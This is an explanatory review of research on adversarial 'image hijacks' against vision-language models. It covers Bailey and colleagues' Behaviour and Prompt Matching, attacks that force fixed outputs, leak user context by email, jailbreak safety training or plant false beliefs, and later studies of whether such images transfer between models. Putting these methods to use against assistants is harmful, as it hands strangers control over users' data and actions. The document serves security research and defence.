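# The reception and later influence of Luke Bailey's Image Hijacks work

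## What the Image Hijacks paper did and found

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In September 2023, Luke Bailey, Euan Ong, Stuart Russell and Scott Emmons, all affiliated with UC Berkeley, released *Image Hijacks*. The paper showed that slight changes to a picture could make an open VLM do what an attacker had chosen, largely regardless of what the user asked. They called such a picture an image hijack. The final version appeared in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues.

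The motivating example in Image Hijacks is an AI personal assistant that has the user's email history, browses the web, downloads files, makes purchases and runs code. Such an assistant will eventually load an image made by a stranger. If that image can control what the model writes, and the assistant turns the model's text into actions, the stranger is acting with the user's data and authority.

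### How a picture can steer a language model

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most open VLMs of 2023 shared. A vision encoder, usually CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers. An adapter (or projector) converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the user's text and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Bailey and colleagues attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which joins CLIP to Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a language model with safety training against harmful requests.

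An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network go wrong. By 2023, researchers had been making them for image classifiers for a decade. The usual method needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Because every step from pixel to output is a smooth calculation, an attacker with that access can work out how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the output, then adjust many pixels to push the output toward the result they want. Text can't be altered this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

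The attacker keeps the picture looking ordinary by limiting how much any pixel value may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps.

An altered image can transfer in two ways. Context transfer means the image still works on the same model when the user types something the attacker did not prepare for. Model transfer means it works on a model the attacker did not use to build it. An attack on a personal assistant always requires context transfer, because the attacker cannot know what the user will ask. It also requires model transfer if the assistant runs on a model whose weights are private.

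### Behaviour Matching and Prompt Matching

The paper's general method, Behaviour Matching, builds context transfer into the search for the image. Write *M*(*x*, *c*) for the model's output given image *x* and user text *c*, and *B*(*c*) for the output the attacker wants in response to *c*. The method looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x,c),\, B(c)\big)$$

where *C* is a large collection of user inputs and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (cross-entropy) measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for each next token are from the wanted ones. In words: find the one image that makes the gap between what the model does and what the attacker wants as small as possible, summed over many different user inputs. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. If *C* is varied enough, the image should also work on inputs outside it.

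Because *B* is a function of what the user typed, the method is more general than forcing one fixed sentence. For instance, the target output can contain the user's own words.

Some behaviours are hard to write down as examples. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Composing thousands of suitable questions and answers would be tedious, while a single written instruction does the job. Prompt Matching, the second method, therefore lets the model supply its own targets:

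$$B_p(c) = M(I,\, p + c)$$

Here *p* is the instruction, *p* + *c* is the instruction followed by the user's text, and *I* is some image. The method then searches for a picture that can replace the written instruction and have the same effect.

Prompt Matching compares full output probabilities because plain-text answers would hold almost no trace of the instruction. In an example from Bailey and colleagues, the model names the same capital of the United States with or without the instruction about the Eiffel Tower. Most ordinary questions are like this, but the probabilities behind the answers can still shift a little, which gives the search something to match on every question. Bailey and colleagues draw a parallel with knowledge distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one and learns more per example from the larger model's probabilities than from its final answers.

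Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, had already tried a more direct method: making an image whose encoding matched that of a written instruction. They failed and blamed the "modality gap": the image encoder and the language model's text embedding come from different models and were not trained to produce similar encodings. Bailey and colleagues met the same obstacle in informal tests. Prompt Matching avoids it by requiring only that the image and the instruction lead to matching outputs.

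### Four attacks on LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues built images for four purposes and tested each on inputs they had held back.

In the specific-string attack, the model must answer every request with one fixed sentence that sends the user to a malicious website. The authors tested this on 1,000 held-out instructions and counted an answer only if it matched the sentence exactly. In the context-leak attack, the model must write a command that emails the user's own text to the attacker, which counted only if it was valid and contained that text. In the jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model must comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. The authors graded responses to 100 harmful requests by hand and did not count a bare "sure, here is how". For the false-belief attack, the one that uses Prompt Matching, they asked 20 questions whose answers depend on whether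 the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome, and again graded the responses by hand.

| Limit on the change (ε) | Specific string | Context leak | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 64/255 | – | – | – | 70% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
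| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The specific-string attack produced the clearest result in the paper. When each pixel value could change by at most four steps, the model output the attacker's exact sentence 94% of the time, on instructions that weren't used to train the image. With a limit of two steps, the attack failed completely. Getting the model to leak its context was harder, which Image Hijacks attributes to the need to both reproduce a template exactly and fill it in correctly.

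Success rates did not always rise with the perturbation budget. The leak succeeded more often at 4/255 than at 8/255, and among the larger budgets, the jailbreak did worst when there was no limit. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so the best available image cannot get worse as the budget grows, and the dips must come from the search or from chance. For the jailbreak, the authors suspect overfitting, in which the model learned to open with an agreeable phrase and then stopped without helping. The rates therefore reflect this particular search, and a better one might achieve higher rates at the same budget.

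The authors also confined the changes to a square patch, to simulate an attacker who controls one picture on a web page that the assistant sees as a screenshot. A fixed patch covering 7% of the pixels achieved a 95% success rate on the specific-string attack, but only 4% on the context leak. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image before the specific-string attack worked. To check that the leak did not depend on the starting picture, they repeated it from five random pictures at 32/255, with a different template each time, and averaged a 90% success rate.

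The table only partly supports the abstract, in which Bailey and colleagues wrote that all four attack types exceed 80% success and that the attacks "require only small image perturbations". The specific-string and jailbreak attacks meet both claims, at 4/255 and 8/255 respectively. The context leak needs 16/255 to exceed 80%. The false-belief attack reached 85% only when there was no limit on changes to the image. It succeeded on two of 20 questions (10%) at 16/255 and on one at 8/255, and it stayed below 80% even at 64/255, a quarter of the whole brightness range. The sample is also small. The 85% represents 17 successes in 20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%, and every question concerned the same invented fact.

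Bailey and colleagues' project page calls the attacks "barely perceptible to humans". This is true of some of them but not of the one that relied on Prompt Matching, which matters because Prompt Matching is the most original part of the paper. The image made without a limit on visible changes also affected the model's answers to questions that the instruction does not mention. When asked which river runs beside the tower, for example, the model named the Tiber.

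### What was new in September 2023

Several groups had attacked VLMs through images in the preceding months. In May, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, made models describe things that were not in the picture. BLIP-2, an open VLM, captioned an altered image of an avocado-shaped armchair as a drawing of a sports car. They built the images using other, public models, without the weights of the models they attacked. This misperception attack gives the model false visual evidence for its ordinary task but does not give it a new task.

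Two papers on making safety-trained models misbehave followed in June. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, tuned one image to make 66 hateful sentences more likely and found that it weakened refusals on unrelated requests. On the open model MiniGPT-4, harmful answers to requests about violence and crime rose from 50% with an ordinary picture to 80% with an adversarial image at ε = 16/255. Carlini and colleagues got LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 to produce chosen toxic phrases with a 100% success rate. These papers had therefore already demonstrated jailbreaking by image and context transfer for jailbreaks.

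In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues came closer to the assistant scenario, since the user is the victim in their work. Their images and sounds made two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, output text chosen by the attacker or follow a hidden instruction for the rest of a conversation. In the second attack, the model stated the instruction in its first reply, where the user could see it, and the instruction then influenced later answers because it was part of the conversation. The researchers presented examples as proofs of concept, gave no success rates and did not limit how much the image could change.

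In August, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) published the closest competing work, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. They made OpenFlamingo produce exact captions by changing images in ways that are hardly visible. With no example images in the prompt, a short target caption succeeded on about 52% of images at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. A longer caption succeeded on 4% and 84% at the same limits. These limits are as small as any in *Image Hijacks*, where the specific-string attack failed entirely at 2/255. But Schlarmann and Hein attacked each image separately under one fixed prompt, while Bailey and colleagues needed a single image to work with a thousand different instructions. The models also differ, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much harder it is to make one image work across contexts.

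Emmons, Bailey and Ong (2023), three of the paper's authors, wrote in the forum post *Image Hijacks* that to the best of their knowledge theirs was the "first demonstration" of inputs that force a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) into an arbitrary behaviour, are barely distinguishable from harmless inputs, and can be produced automatically from examples of the behaviour. If "behaviour" includes outputting a fixed sentence, Schlarmann and Hein had done this a month earlier, at least for one prompt at a time. The claim is much stronger if a behaviour is a rule for responding to whatever the user types. The best evidence for it is then the context leak, which worked 90% of the time at 16/255 even though the right output differs for every user. "Arbitrary" is still an overstatement, because the paper tested four behaviours and could induce one of them only with conspicuous changes.

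The authors were more careful in the paper itself, where they described the other attacks as concurrent work. They claimed novelty for Prompt Matching, the systematic measurement of several attacks under several constraints, and the comparison with text attacks beyond jailbreaking. The five papers above also lacked the context leak and the patch tests. The authors' account of their contribution seems fair. Others had shown that images could make a VLM misbehave, and Bailey and colleagues put a range of such attacks into one framework and measured whether they still worked when the user input changed.

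The forum post also explains why its authors thought the work mattered for AI safety. An agent acts through its text output, so an attacker who controls the text could control the agent. They wanted AI companies to compete on robustness and outside auditors to test for it, and they suggested that auditors could use hijacks to probe a model for dangerous abilities. They also thought that hijacks might affect who is liable when an AI system causes harm. One commenter replied that people who doubt the relevance of such research tend to question the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who would attack and how.

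Much of that doubt concerns the attacker's access to the model. The experiments leave little question that an attacker who has LLaVA's weights can control its output, and other researchers could check whether the same is true of newer open models. It was less clear whether a hijack could work on a model the attacker cannot inspect. The authors' images failed on models they had not used in training, but they hoped that training images on more models at once would help. They also concluded, from a comparison with one text attack, that images were a stronger means of attack than text at the time.

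Finally, Bailey and colleagues argued that if protecting VLMs is as hard as protecting image classifiers, the problem could stay unsolved for years. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images for testing classifiers, the best accuracy under attack at 8/255 had risen only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

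## Tests of whether one image works on other models

### The 2023 tests

*Image Hijacks* includes a short test of model transfer. Bailey and colleagues built specific-string images on LLaVA and tried them on BLIP-2, an open VLM with a different language model, then did the reverse. The success rate was 0% both ways. The false-belief images also failed on other models, though they checked this only informally.

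Next, they built a single image using two models at once, an idea they took from attacks on text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had used open language models to find nonsense strings that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, whose weights were private. An image that works on several models may exploit a weakness they share, which a model outside the group might also have. The method, Ensembled Behaviour Matching, searches for an image with a low total Behaviour Matching loss across all the attacked models.

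The image optimized on both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another open VLM, made LLaVA output the attacker's sentence 99.8% of the time and InstructBLIP 80.6%. It never worked on BLIP-2, which was not used to make the image. However, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, meaning the image made the attacker's sentence somewhat more likely. Bailey and colleagues concluded that "shared weaknesses exist" and that optimizing an image on more models might make it work on others.

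The falling loss was weak evidence for this. If the loss is the usual average per token, a value of 5 means that the model gives each correct token a probability of around 0.7%, and a value of 3 means around 5%. The attack succeeds only if the model gets every token of the sentence right, which would almost never happen at 5% per token. The authors also ran the search several times and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2. An attacker without access to the target model could not choose a run that way.

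### A follow-up on more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues), first released in July 2024, was a much larger test that attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs. Its 16 authors included Bailey and Emmons, who had worked together before at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Bailey lists Emmons as his adviser. The group presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024 under a more neutral title, *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, and published it at ICLR in 2025.

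Researchers had good reasons to expect that an image hijack made for one model would work on others. Adversarial images often transfer from one image classifier to another, and text jailbreaks had apparently transferred between language models.

The study covers jailbreaks only. For each attack, the researchers looked for one image that made harmful and useful answers more likely across a set of harmful requests. This is essentially Ensembled Behaviour Matching with a jailbreak as the target behaviour. They put no limit on how much the pixels could change.

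Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that differ in known ways, such as their vision encoder, language model or training data. The researchers added 18 of their own by combining six newer language models with three choices of vision encoder. Having so many related models let them change one factor at a time and test whether images still transferred, which Bailey and colleagues could not do with only three models.

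The researchers used three datasets of harmful requests and answers. AdvBench, which Bailey and colleagues had also used, has 520 pairs, and its answers always begin with "Sure". The researchers adapted a second set of the same size from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model. They used language models to generate the third, which has about 60,000 pairs on 51 topics. If the stock phrases in AdvBench had caused a failure, the results would have differed between the datasets.

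To measure success, they had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions), then rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. They also tried two classifiers made for this purpose but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgments. The score is an average rating, not an attack success rate, so 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5 out of 5.

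### Unrelated models

Schaeffer and colleagues first built images on one model at a time, using 30 different models. Every image jailbroke the model it was built on, and doing so took about as long whether or not the language model had safety training. This extends the 2023 finding on context transfer from LLaVA to many more models.

None of the images worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. The choice of dataset made no difference, nor did starting the search from a photograph or from random noise. In 2023, too, the image that hijacked InstructBLIP had no effect on BLIP-2, although Schaeffer and colleagues list EVA-CLIP as the vision encoder for both.

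The researchers then built images on eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. This was the most direct test of the 2023 hope that adding models would rule out images that depend on the quirks of particular models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on held-out requests, but no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss, so adding models had barely made the search harder.

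Niu and colleagues (2024) had reported more success, writing that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 could jailbreak several other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues were not sure why the results differed, but they offered some plausible reasons. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not start with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer. This doesn't explain all of the earlier results, but it shows why a claim of transfer needs a baseline.

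Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found almost no transfer from an early-fusion model, which is trained from the start on images and text converted into one shared set of tokens. The failure is therefore not limited to VLMs that use an adapter.

### Close relatives

After images failed to transfer between unrelated models, Schaeffer and colleagues tried conditions that should make transfer easier. They used four VLMs with the same vision encoder, language model and random starting weights in the adapter. They trained one on the standard LLaVA 1.5 data and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image built on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. This partial transfer was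 the first in the study.

The next pair of models started from identical weights and differed only in the order of training. One-stage training updates the adapter and the language model together from the beginning. Two-stage training updates the adapter alone first, then both together. An image built on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to giving the adapter different starting weights for the joint training. They took the result as a strong hint that transfer depends on how information from the image enters the language model.

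To see how quickly transfer disappears, the researchers used an image to attack a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried the same image on later versions of that model. The effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. The researchers mention elsewhere that random sampling alone can change scores by around 10 percentage points, so there may have been little real effect left by then.

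In the last experiment, they tested ensembles again, this time with nine closely related VLMs. Any differences from a common one-stage model were limited to the training data, the number of passes or the training stages. For each target, they built images on one, two or all eight of the other models. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew for every target except the two-stage model, and with eight models the score came close to its maximum. The two-stage model resisted even the image built on all eight others.

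The improvement from two models to eight is informative because the researchers had chosen the pairs to be as close to the target as possible. The six added models were mostly less closely related to it, and they still helped. But some of the targets were very easy. For example, one was a model trained for one and a half passes through the data, and the attacker already had versions from earlier and later in its training.

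### What this means for the 2023 hope

Bailey and colleagues were right that attacking more models can help, but only if those models closely resemble the target. An image optimized against eight near-copies of the target worked on it, but using eight assorted VLMs was no better than using one. Attackers will rarely have eight near-copies of a private model, so the method is of little use where transfer matters most.

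The follow-up measured jailbreaks, whereas the 2023 ensemble test measured whether models produced a fixed sentence. The follow-up's failures are probably stronger evidence against transfer, because a jailbreak gets some credit if the answer is harmful and useful in any wording, while the specific-string attack fails if a single character is wrong.

A later experiment with fixed targets also shows that measuring only whether an image affects a model can be misleading. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) built images using groups of two to four open VLMs, then used a second program to hide the resulting pattern in ordinary photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The photographs altered 66.4% of 6,615 replies, but only 0.756% of the replies contained anything related to what the attacker wanted, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the tests,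 and its replies never changed, even though it was one of the models used to build the images.

These figures are an imperfect measure of transfer between models, because the tested models included some that the attack had used and because, according to Liu and Lao, hiding the pattern in a photograph erases part of the target. The figures do show that an image can disturb nearly every answer from most models while giving the attacker almost no control. This is another reason to give little weight to the lower loss on BLIP-2 in 2023.

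Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that they had largely failed to find them despite serious efforts. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ways of searching for an image, which they thought might have led to significantly different findings. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supported their caution by reporting better transfer when the search restricts what the image can look like. Schaeffer and colleagues also had no precise definition of "highly similar", so a developer can't use their result to predict whether two models are close enough for an image that works on one to work on the other.

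### Open models and their derivatives

Poor transfer protects a model only if the attacker lacks its weights. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every VLM they attacked directly, and an attacker can directly attack a product built on an unmodified open model because the weights are public. Bailey and colleagues had made this point in 2023, noting that many consumer applications run on open models. The poor transfer found in the follow-up therefore doesn't reduce the original threat to applications that use those models unmodified.

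Many companies train an open model further and keep the new weights private, so an attacker may have the original model but not the retrained one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested this case with two sizes of Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba. They retrained different parts of each model on data meant to improve its safety, then tried images made using the original model. The table compares ordinary adversarial images, at several perturbation budgets, with an attack that Wang and colleagues designed to keep working after retraining.

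| Parts retrained | Ordinary images, 2B model | Ordinary images, 7B model | Attack designed for derivatives, 2B model | Attack designed for derivatives, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Language model and adapter | 24–47% | 43–65% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| All parts | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

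The ordinary images fit the pattern in the follow-up. They still worked to some extent when the vision encoder stayed the same and failed completely once it changed. The specially designed attack still succeeded at least 86.5% of the time, so a company that tested only ordinary images might wrongly conclude that retraining the encoder had solved the problem.

For that figure, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it began with the agreeable phrase they were aiming for and contained no stock refusal. Bailey and colleagues were stricter and required real help. The attack also adds wording to the user's request, so it is more useful to a user trying to jailbreak a model than to a stranger who controls only the image. Without the added wording, success on the fully retrained 7B model fell to 17.7%. But when the researchers gave that model the beginnings of texts to continue, adding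 the image alone raised the share of toxic continuations from 15% to 58%.

Retraining alone can also weaken a model's safety. After Wang and colleagues retrained the language model of the 7B version on general-purpose data, it failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests with no attack, up from 0.4%. When an image seems to work on a retrained model, lost safety training may therefore explain the result more than the image does.

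Wang and colleagues designed their attack to work on derivatives of the model they attacked. They report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of that model.

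## Why hijack images rarely transfer, and which image attacks do

### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that their images failed on new models because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The text attack by Zou and colleagues, which inspired their study, searches for a nonsense suffix of about 20 tokens. A vocabulary of up to 160,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{100}$ such suffixes. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values with 256 settings each, which allows about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ images. The search can nearly always find one that exploits a quirk of the model under attack, and nothing steers it toward weaknesses that other models share.

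This conjecture would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took no more steps than jailbreaking one. It also implies that adding models to the group will not be enough to make images transfer reliably, because each added model rules out too few images. Schaeffer and colleagues thought reliable transfer might require restricting the image or improving the search.

The number of possible images can't fully explain why hijack images rarely transfer, though. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, which also have a huge number of possible inputs. Even at the 32 × 32 size used in CIFAR-10, there are about $10^{7{,}400}$ possible images. Jailbreak images also transferred between near-copies of the same VLM, although the attacker had just as many images to choose from. Those models had much more in common internally.

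### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-space attacks, which change a model's input, from representation-space attacks, which change its internal encoding of that input. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks usually transfer only if the two models have similar internal encodings.

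They begin with a simple network that encodes an input $x$ as a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network uses the same encoding after a rotation $Q$, with weights that compensate for it:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. A data-space attack on one therefore transfers perfectly to the other.

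A two-dimensional example shows why a representation-space attack may not transfer. Suppose the first network encodes an input as (3, 2) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. If $Q$ is a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation, the second network encodes the same input as (2, −3) and has weights (0, −1), so its output is also 3. An attacker adds (1, 0) to the encoding, the most damaging change of that size for the first network, and the first network's output rises to 4. The same addition changes the second network's encoding to (3, −3), but because of the rotation, its output stays at 3.

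More generally, the share of the harm that carries over is $R = \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The average size of the transferred effect, ignoring its direction, is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models with around seven billion parameters, the average effect that transfers is about 1.2% of the original. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, this average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions halve it. They describe the harm as falling exponentially, but only their upper bound on the chance of strong transfer does so. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries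 over is less than three in a billion.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, so the case for their hypothesis rests mostly on experiments.

### Tests on real models

The classifier test used ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random seeds. Each attack was a single change meant to make the networks mistake images of one class for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been attacked. Changes to the encoding at an inner layer were much less successful on new networks. Those at the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking as many as seven networks at once did not help.

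For language models, the researchers compared text attacks with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the user's words in the model's input. These vectors have the same form as the ones the model uses for words, but they need not match any real word. The researchers built soft prompts that jailbroke one model, then tried them on others that accept vectors of the same length. Across eight models in three groups, the soft prompts almost never worked on a new model.

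That result fits both explanations, because a soft prompt also has far more free values than a text suffix. A second experiment helps distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model further on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related versions. Soft prompts built on one version often worked just as well on the others. The attacker had as much freedom as in the first experiment, but the models were much more similar internally.

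Average cosine similarity supports this reading better than their other similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two models' encodings, averaged above 0.9 for every pair of related versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was above 0.99 for related versions but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. In its standard linear form, CKA ignores rotations, the difference that blocks transfer in the proof.

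The researchers then built text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, with some sign of better transfer between models that shared a language model. They gave the VLMs no image, so this was in effect another test of language models. Still, image jailbreaks had failed completely between unrelated models from the same suite. Text attacks do transfer better than image attacks, but the difference is less sharp than a simple rule would suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues note that *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade et al., 2024) had disputed how well text attacks transfer.

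To find where VLMs diverge, Gupta and colleagues compared how the models encoded 100 images at several stages. Just after the adapter, no two VLMs had similar encodings. By the last layer of the language model, the encodings of VLMs built on the same language model had become very similar again. The researchers then skipped the image and the adapter, and altered the encoding that the language model receives. Those alterations transferred. An outside attacker can't do this to a private model, but the experiment suggests that the adapter stops image jailbreaks from transferring. This fits the earlier finding that an image built on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, whose adapter had gone through an extra round of training.

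### Does an image act like an internal change?

The explanation assumes that text is data for a VLM, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal state. Gupta and colleagues state this premise but do not prove it, and they compare the image to a brain implant.

The premise seems odd at first because an image is also an input. The proof implies that image attacks would transfer perfectly between two VLMs that computed the same function of images and text. The adapter results make the premise more plausible. Each VLM learns its own mapping from pixels to the vectors its language model receives, so one hijack image can produce quite different vectors in different models. On this view, the models behave alike on ordinary images but not on the unusual ones that attackers make.

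The lack of transfer is harder to explain for early-fusion models. They have no such adapter, yet Rando and colleagues found almost no transfer from the one they attacked. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also encode images in dissimilar ways, but they studied only adapter models. They also warn that their soft prompt attacks gave unstable results and that their similarity measures are heuristics that no one has shown to be sufficient for predicting transfer. If models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, as some researchers argue, attacks of this kind could transfer better in future.

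The premise also fails for some image attacks, which transfer well. Gupta and colleagues point out that these attacks tend to alter an image's meaning, aim for generally toxic output, or target one case at a time. They could not tell which of these differences mattered most.

### False images and hidden instructions

In 2023, Bailey and colleagues distinguished attacks that change what an image seems to show from hijacks, which hide an instruction in the image. This distinction accounts for much of the pattern. The image attacks that already transferred, such as the misperception attack by Zhao and colleagues, were of the first kind, and Bailey and colleagues warned that the methods for transferring them would not simply extend to hidden instructions.

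Misperception attacks transfer because vision encoders trained on similar pictures and captions represent what an image shows in largely similar ways, but this training gives no reason to expect the same pattern of pixels to mean "ignore the user" across models.

By 2026, these attacks worked on most leading models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that models would describe them as other scenes, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the tested model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target scene to be close enough in meaning. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten frontier models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

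An earlier method, M-Attack, averaged 36.2% on the same ten models. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced it claimed a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues gave both methods the same three surrogate models, so the choice of surrogates does not explain the gap. The drop from over 90% to 36.2% is harder to interpret, because the models were newer but the test conditions may also have differed. The lead was smaller over two more recent methods, which averaged 65.5% and 64.6%, although they used four and five surrogates.

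The size of the change to the image still matters. On six of the models, Nie and colleagues' success rate fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when they halved the change from 16/255 to 8/255.

A misperception attack gives the model no new task, but it can still do real damage because the false scene also affects tasks other than description. When the researchers asked six models questions about altered images, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a content moderation test, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence. On GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

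In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested newer models. Their best misperception attack succeeded 36.8% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5. On a different set of photographs, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%. These rates are lower than Nie and colleagues' average, but the two studies used different attacks and photographs, so the difference does not show that the newer models are more robust.

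### Jailbreak images

Jailbreak images transfer less well, but some now work on other models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues built a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tried it on others. They attribute its transfer to a search that favours simple, robust patterns and rewards an answer's meaning rather than its exact words.

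The table below shows their results on commercial models. They tested the first three models on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, and the last two on a different set.

| Model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The attack raised the average for the first three models, all small or older, from 20% to 32.26%. It had almost no effect on GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often when attacked. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the size of these two larger models, since the image had transferred better to smaller models in earlier tests.

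Besides the image, the attack adds wording to the user's request that tells the model how to begin its answer. On four open models that the researchers had not used to build the image, the altered text alone succeeded 40.8% of the time on one set of requests, and adding the image raised this to 71.8%. On one of the four, LLaVA-1.6, the text worked slightly better without the image. For the commercial models, the researchers compared only the full attack with no attack, so it is unclear how much of the 12 points came from the image.

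These results give some support to the conjecture about free values. When Cui and colleagues removed the restrictions on the image, the average success rate on the four open models fell from 71.8% to 52.0%. The restricted images also developed letter-like shapes, which the researchers think many VLMs recognise because their training includes reading text. If so, the attack works partly because the models share the ability to read text. An older attack, FigStep, uses that ability more directly by putting the harmful request into the picture as readable text. It needs a new picture for each request, but in the same study it succeeded 66.5% of the time across five open models.

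Cui and colleagues say their result challenges the "current belief" that transfer requires several surrogates, and they cite Bailey and colleagues as a source of that belief. The 2023 evidence was much weaker than this citation implies. Bailey and colleagues only hoped that more surrogates would help, and the image they optimized on two models never worked on the third.

In *FORCE* (CVPR 2026), Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) left the user's request unchanged, so their results show more directly what an image can do. They found that ordinary jailbreak images could stop working after even tiny changes to the weights of the model they were built on. Their own images transfer somewhat better because they depend less on features specific to that model.

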